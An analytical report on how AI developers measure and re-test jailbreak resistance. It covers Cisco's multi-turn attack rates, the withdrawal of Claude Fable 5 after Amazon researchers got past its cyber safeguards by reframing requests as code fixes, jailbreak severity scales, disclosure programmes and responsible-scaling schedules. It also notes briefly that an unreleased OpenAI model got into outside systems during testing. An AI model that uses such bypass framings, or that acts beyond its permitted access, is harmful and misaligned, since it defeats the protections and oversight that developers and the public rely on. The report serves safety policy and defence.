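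The comparison of settings has fewer confounding differences because it uses the same model and tests. Turning on reasoning, which lets Grok 4.1 Fast work through a problem before answering, lowered the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that reasoning is off by default. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and then used the default setting would face about twice the attack success rate it had measured.

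FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Its leaderboard may therefore overstate the protection customers get if they choose a lower level to save money.

Cisco's percentages are weak evidence of how models handle the most dangerous requests. Its prompts covered a wide range of content, including profanity and hate speech, and the researchers chose many because they were likely to succeed. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. Cisco also sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers conclude that a model's own defences are not enough. That is a reason to seek independent confirmation, though commercial bias would not easily explain the difference between the two settings.

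Conley and Chang propose two numerical triggers for review. Under the first, a company would hold back a new version if the success rate rose by more than three percentage points for any of the three most effective kinds of prompt or the three weakest content areas. They chose three points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-prompt rate, 2.11 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and each kind makes up only part of that set. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the margin would be about nine points, so chance alone would often set off a three-point trigger. A company could test more prompts of each kind or set a higher trigger.

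The second trigger requires a manual review when the single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, which was true of eight of the 15 models. It would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but not Claude Opus 4.5, although attacks on that model succeeded five times as often in multi-turn conversations as with single prompts. The gap is useful as a warning that one test can't replace the other, but a company deciding whether to release a model would also need a limit on the multi-turn rate itself.

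## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Three days later the US government restricted both models, and Anthropic switched them off for all users. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, though the models themselves had not changed since release. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass mattered.

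The fullest account is Anthropic's own, and much of the government's side comes from unnamed officials.

### From 9 June to 1 July

Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models also worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

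Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask a large cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that Amazon doesn't share the details. The account of Jassy's calls therefore depends on unnamed sources.

On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). (The Decoder attaches the 90-minute deadline to this letter, but Axios and Herrera and Nolan both place it earlier.)

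The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone at about 10 p.m.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied partly on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export-control law, which an expert told Reuters the Commerce Department had never used. The order was also legally unusual because, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, the department had consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export.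 A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first. There is a case for this sequence, because a short list of vetted users will make fewer attempts at misuse than the general public would.

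On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been available for a little over three days before being withdrawn for about 18. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

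### The dispute over severity

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's case on 13 June, saying that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports Sacks as saying that the government wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

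In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", although it had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

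Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work on security at Microsoft, to review Amazon's report. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her findings. Fable 5 had refused to look for security problems in some faulty code but agreed to repair it, which required finding the problems first. The researchers then, with some manual work, turned the repairs into test scripts. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as reviewer, but about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar case.

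The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the bypass had produced. If other tools find the same flaws, the bypass adds almost no harm beyond what an attacker could already do, even if it works every time. The officials seem to have been more worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards. One told Axios that no other model had matched Mythos. If a simple change of wording gets someone past the outer safeguards, another change might give them access to abilities that only Mythos has.

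The signatories of the open letter replied that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes Mythos 5 as more effective at this work than any other model. Anthropic made a better defence, which was that it had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A bypass that unblocks only requests in this margin gives an attacker little, and it is weak evidence that the same attacker could unblock the dangerous ones.

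Anthropic seems to have been right about this bypass. The officials' wider worry was reasonable, but a report about easy flaws could not settle it. That would have required testing the technique on flaws that only Mythos could find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

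The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, although Anthropic said that officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The administration and Anthropic had also long been in dispute over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. If these concerns contributed to the order, re-testing the jailbreak could not have fully resolved them.

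### Re-tests and a new classifier

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

This is good evidence that attackers could have got these results elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what else the technique could do, because Anthropic compared the models only on flaws that Amazon's researchers had already found, and both strong and weak models can find easy flaws. The company also gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so a model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries would count the same as one that finds it every time.

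Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new safeguard classifier against the reported technique, and says it blocks over 99% of attempts. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was probably too pessimistic about the fix, but her second prediction was right. Anthropic says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It hasn't said how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection is worth the disruption. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before the change.

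The 99% figure comes from a test of one known technique, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts or keeps trying. Anthropic says that when the technique gets through, the model's answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that found the same flaws in the re-test. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user still gets much the same help. By Anthropic's argument, then, the classifier can't have reduced the risk by much. Its main benefit was probably meeting the government's demand for a fix.

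CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but this is still Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. Lutnick was less specific in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the 18 days did more to improve knowledge of the model than to make it safer.

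### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in early July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws.

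The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
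- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets zero.

The grader adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

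A grader may raise the calculated level, for example because the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon, but nobody may lower it. This restriction makes sense when the grader works for the company that built the model, because that company usually has more reason to play a finding down than to exaggerate it. However, a grader who wants a low level can still produce one by giving low scores on the axes.

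Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a very large number of servers used. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell today would be doing the same thing, but the attacker would gain no capability because every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

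The no-lowering rule stops a grader from overruling the calculation, but a new calculation with a new baseline can still come out lower. It can also come out higher if a secret technique leaks and its discoverability score rises. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and anyone relying on an old one should first check what other tools can now do and whether the technique has become public.

Measuring against other tools has the same drawback here as it had for gpt-oss. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of other companies' models get a lower rating, even though attackers are better equipped than before.

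The scale would have clarified the argument over Fable 5 but not settled it. Anthropic's re-tests indicate that Amazon's bypass added no capability, which would make it CJS-0. If officials had scored the capability gain at just 1, the other axes would also have counted, and two of them would have been high because the technique took little skill and the press had described it by 15 June. The rating depends on who scores the capability gain and which other models they test. Scorers can also disagree when they use the same scale, as the two different ratings of the EchoLeak flaw showed.

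### CNAS's proposals

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, before the controls had ended. They mostly correspond to Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can other people get it or reproduce it? | Discoverability, ease of weaponisation | Diffusion |
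| Does it still work in long conversations and agents' tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is worth measuring separately. Cisco's tests found large differences between single prompts and longer conversations, and a jailbreak that lasts throughout an agent's task can do much more damage than one that produces a single answer.

The proposals differ more over who should do the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for new jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public. In the Fable case, the comparison with other models came from Anthropic, the company under investigation, which published it only after the order.

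CNAS would then match the response to the rating. In order of increasing severity, the options are a simple patch, wider changes to the safeguards, restricting access to users with a verified identity, and cutting off the public. CNAS would also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Some of these options need preparation, as became clear when Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

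CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to meet monthly with AI companies to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its stronger automated attack only a month after Anthropic's best red-teaming result. Officials who met once a year could easily have still been relying on a January assessment in June.

The monthly meetings are a review cycle, and an outside report is a trigger. A trigger works better if somebody has decided beforehand who checks the report and how fast. For instance, a company and its regulator might agree that an independent team will reproduce any credible report within two days and compare the result with other models within five. The model would stay available in the meantime unless the first check showed an ability no other model has. Under that rule, Amazon's report would probably have led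 to a week of testing and a patch. Cylance's customers kept their antivirus product while the company fixed a far better documented bypass.

A government process would have its own bias. An administration in a dispute with a company may not be the best judge of that company's models, and CNAS doesn't explain how to protect CAISI or the NSA from political pressure. Kahn repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit code.

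### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Amazon could get its finding to the Treasury secretary within hours. Most researchers have no such contacts, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that many have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He says companies dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards.

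Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google prefers that people report jailbreaks using buttons in its products, which leave no room to explain the method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

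OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people who have been admitted to a programme and have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to warn the competitor. Researchers outside the programmes take a legal risk, because looking for harmful outputs breaks the companies' usage policies.

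Companies then rate the severity of the reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish, and they have an obvious interest in rating them as minor. When Anthropic judged the bypass of Fable 5 to be minor, it had recently filed to list its shares. Outside experts supported that judgement, but a company with weaker evidence would have had the same reasons to reach it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help prove negligence.

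Anthropic opened a much better route for reporting jailbreaks after the June order. Anyone can submit a possible cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell other affected companies immediately and publish the jailbreak once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome these terms but attribute them to government pressure more than to the size of the risk, since Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks is still closed. The cyber programme also pays nothing, so anyone who could sell a jailbreak has little incentive to report it.

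For now, they want every developer to accept reports year-round, publish its grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they want an outside clearinghouse to take over the grading. It would warn all affected companies and the government at the same time, set the companies a deadline to fix the problem, and publish statistics on how long each company took. CERT/CC, which handled the Cylance bypass, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

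A clearinghouse seems better placed to assign severity grades than the developer or a government department, provided it can get access to enough models. Without that access, it could not measure an attacker's baseline and would have to rely on the developer's claims about the most important axis.

### The scale and the safeguards since July

In late November, Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, published the same month, has four very similar measures. If the industry adopts a common standard, it will probably look much like the July proposal, but companies can't yet rely on either version.

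FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its July tests, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by early August someone had found one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Someone may also find one for Fable 5.

Anthropic has also said that its classifiers should always block requests to write malware, among others, and should allow routine work such as fixing simple flaws in code. Amazon's researchers had asked for something very close to this routine work, so the classifier added in June probably blocks some requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow.

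Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, but it sees a benefit in the model finding and fixing those that many others can find. Each new model from a competitor can therefore move some vulnerabilities from the first group to the second. To keep its classifier up to date, Anthropic has to keep testing its competitors' models as well as its own.

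## How AI developers schedule the re-testing of their safeguards

A developer that knows how many hours it takes to jailbreak its model still has to decide when to measure again and when to stop offering the model. Both decisions depend on how much harm a developer prevents by making jailbreaks take a given amount of effort. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to estimate this and keep the estimate current. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Theirs concerns an imaginary chatbot that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the harm the chatbot adds below a chosen threshold.

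### From jailbreak effort to expected harm

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get answers to these requests from the protected model, in any order they like. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests answered.

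Account bans would distort this test, because red-teamers would spend their time opening new accounts. The developer therefore tells them when it would have banned them, without actually doing so, and adds the delay a ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

To turn effort into harm, the developer also needs a model of how persistent attackers are. In the version that Clymer and colleagues use, the expected harm per year is

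R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t. Experts estimate all of these, partly from tests of what the model can do.

Safeguards enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker needs r answers and would get Q answers a day from an unprotected model, which takes r/Q days. If jailbreaking adds E(r) days, then

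pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = pᵤ(r/Q),

where pₛ is the chance of success with safeguards and pᵤ the chance without them. An attacker who would have had a 10% chance after 30 days now needs 30 days plus the jailbreaking time to reach the same 10%, and many will have given up by then. The developer finally subtracts the harm it would expect if the chatbot did not exist, so the result counts only harm beyond the attacker's baseline.

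Testing continues after release. Red-teamers may search for months, follow social media, and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. Each new finding changes the effort curve and therefore the estimate. If the estimate is approaching the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Expected harm rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish their attempts. With the example's settings, it took three months to reach the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough.

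The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year would like to misuse a chatbot for an attack, but fewer of them persist when jailbreaking takes longer. Each person who persists adds $1 million of expected harm, and the developer's threshold is $20 million a year.

| Jailbreaking effort | People who persist | Expected added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 5 | $5 million |
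| 40 hours | 10 | $10 million |
| 20 hours | 20 | $20 million |

The red team currently needs 80 hours to break the safeguards, and better attack methods have been halving that time every two months. If this continues, the risk estimate will reach the developer's threshold in four months. A fix takes three months, which leaves a month to spare. Then someone publishes a technique that cuts the time to 40 hours. The risk estimate is still only half the threshold, but it will now reach it in two months, a month before the fix is ready. The developer must restrict access until then or exceed its own limit.

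To avoid this, the developer has to start work when the forecast for three months ahead reaches $20 million. Since the expected harm doubles every two months, that happens when the current expected harm is 20/2^1.5, or about $7 million. If a fix took one month instead of three, the developer could wait until it reached about $14 million.

### Weak points in the estimate

The estimate is proportional to the number of people who attempt such an attack each year, which nobody knows. In the example, having 200 would-be attackers instead of 100 would cut the time until the threshold is reached from four months to two, as the new technique did. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious guesses but warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily.

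The estimate is more trustworthy as a measure of change than as an absolute figure. If the experts' figure for attempts is ten times too low both before and after a new jailbreak, the ratio between the two estimates is still correct. A developer can then tell that its safeguards have become four times worse, but not whether the true figure is under the threshold. This assumes, as the simulation does, that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, although a well-publicised one probably would.

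The choice of testers is another source of error. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn more when they succeed, and own no shares in the company. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so an organised group would need a separate safety case. Even a skilled team is small compared with a chatbot's user base. If each person has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month, 20 red-teamers have about a 2% chance of finding one, while 10,000 curious users are almost certain to. Any user who finds one can make it available to others by posting it online.

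A comparison that Anthropic (2026) published in October 2026 suggests that human testers can miss a lot. The company compared an automated red-teaming system it had built with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

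An effort estimate based on the bounties alone could therefore be far too high for an attacker with similar software. Anthropic designed this comparison and judged the result itself, and its summary does not specify how much access the system had to the classifiers beyond what outsiders have. If it had inside access, real attackers would need longer than two days.

The developer may not know that a jailbreak exists. In the simulation, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month begins only when it notices the rising risk, so it has two months to notice. Buying jailbreaks on black markets can reveal those that are for sale, but a small group may keep one to itself for longer than two months, especially if the jailbreak also fools the classifiers that would have recorded an attack.

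Clymer and colleagues also accept that their method does not work for harm that takes only days, and they leave this problem open. If one jailbreak lets someone do serious damage within a week, responding within a month is too slow. Some cyberattacks may well be that fast, and the developer would then need either a large safety margin from the start or a way to cut off access within hours.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

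Many developers first scheduled their reviews around what a model could do. This makes sense when the developer argues that a model needs no special safeguards because it is too weak to help with serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this argument an inability safety case. The developer has to test again when the model becomes more capable or people find ways to get more out of it.

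Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs to argue that its safeguards keep people from misusing those capabilities. The Google DeepMind paper describes this argument as a control safety case. A new jailbreak can invalidate it even if the model hasn't changed, so a developer that still reviews only after capability gains will test too late or test the wrong thing. Anthropic's policy is an example of a schedule that kept part of its old form after the argument for safety changed.

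Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company originally scheduled full assessments every three months. In October 2024, it changed this to every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency is a fourfold increase. The company said the three-month interval had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones.

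Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it finished the last evaluations under the old rule three days late. Some of them also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The delay hardly matters, but the omissions could have mattered, because even a timely test understates the risk if it gets less out of a model than an attacker would. Anthropic judged the danger of a serious underestimate to be low.

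These assessments mainly tested whether a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Once Anthropic began deploying models with such safeguards in May 2025, its argument that they were safe depended on the safeguards continuing to work.

### Anthropic's current policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and replaced the old intervals with Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its safeguards, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The table compares version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on 8 July, with the proposal for the imaginary chatbot.

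| | Clymer and colleagues | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Continuous testing | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Triggers | A forecast that harm will exceed the threshold | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a model with significantly greater risks |
| Deadline after a trigger | One month to reduce the risk | For an internal model, 30 days to publish an analysis |
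| Who decides | The developer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases |
| Tests of safeguards | Continuous, with effort measured in hours | Continual, but with no set interval or measure of effort |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This extra check is sensible because the comparison can hide a growing total risk.

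Both of the policy's triggers for an early analysis concern new models. If someone published a technique the day after a Risk Report that halved the effort needed to jailbreak Anthropic's classifiers, the policy would not require a new public analysis until the next report, up to six months later. Cheaper attacks, wider access and new tools would not require an earlier analysis either.

Anthropic's staff would probably re-test much sooner than that. The policy provides for using red-teaming, bug bounties and intelligence about attackers to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks. The table of contents that Anthropic published with its February report lists a section on the availability of universal jailbreaks and the company's response to them. But outsiders might not learn of a serious change until the next report.

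The standard for the safeguards is also hard to check. Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025. A classifier could match that system's results against the attacks of 2025 and still fail against those of 2026. The policy sets no threshold, in hours or success rate, at which Anthropic would have to act, and the company says it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

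### Reports on time, with a gap in the safeguards

Anthropic has kept to its new schedule so far. It published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, less than six months after the rewritten policy took effect. The report described the company's models and safeguards as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked that a 30-day delay would have seemed fine a year before but now seemed long. If the next report appears at the six-month limit, the information in this one will be seven months old by then.

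The August report also disclosed a failure that on-schedule reviews had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biological-weapons classifiers did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

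Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had sent. Of the 1,197 conversations it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations, but staff read none of the conversations it didn't flag.

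A little-used route with no classifier can let through more dangerous requests than all the protected routes combined. Suppose people send 10,000 dangerous requests, 1% of them by a route on which the classifier is off. If the classifier stops 99.9% of the others, about 10 get past it, while all 100 on the open route reach the model. The model may still refuse some of these 110 or so requests, but even a perfect classifier on the protected routes would reduce their number by less than a tenth. More jailbreak testing on the protected routes would not detect the requests arriving by the open route.

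Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, did not cover the contractor platforms. The company has since corrected the report's conclusion, raising its rating of the risk from its models at that time from very low to low. It also thinks other unknown gaps are more likely, given this discovery. A routine check that each safeguard is switched on would take little effort, but it would have found this gap only if someone had included the contractor platforms in the list of places to check.

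In April, an outside tip exposed a second problem. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The tip worked well as a trigger for this response, but it came after the access had been open for several weeks.

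Independent reviewers might find such gaps earlier. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so when the August report came out. The policy requires a review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. About once a year, another outside reviewer must check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk assessment but agrees that the risk is low.

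Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. These are not hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company finished its automated red-teaming system on 6 October, almost three months before the target in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It moved a deadline for experimental security projects from May to the end of September, and later reported broadly meeting the new deadline. It completed a study of how long to keep user data and then decided not to set a new dated goal on the subject. Anthropic records each change publicly.

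### OpenAI's framework under pressure from events

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, version 2 of which was published in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates models, makes decisions and discloses results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on dangerous capabilities in three areas, including biology and chemistry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that the passages on safeguards set no level of assurance. Without one, no test result would count as a failure, however often OpenAI re-tested its safeguards.

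OpenAI's choice of risk areas also affects what it has to review. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI may still study them, but the framework sets no threshold for a new test result to cross when a risk is outside it.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that was attacked. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives these as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

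eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of the framework. Version 2 was then sixteen months old. The early evidence about Astra is an example of a capability trigger that worked before release. The Hugging Face incident was a much worse kind of trigger, because the harm had already happened when it prompted the review.

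In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI continued to base its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has treated the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.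 It would still delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it had a clear lead over its competitors.

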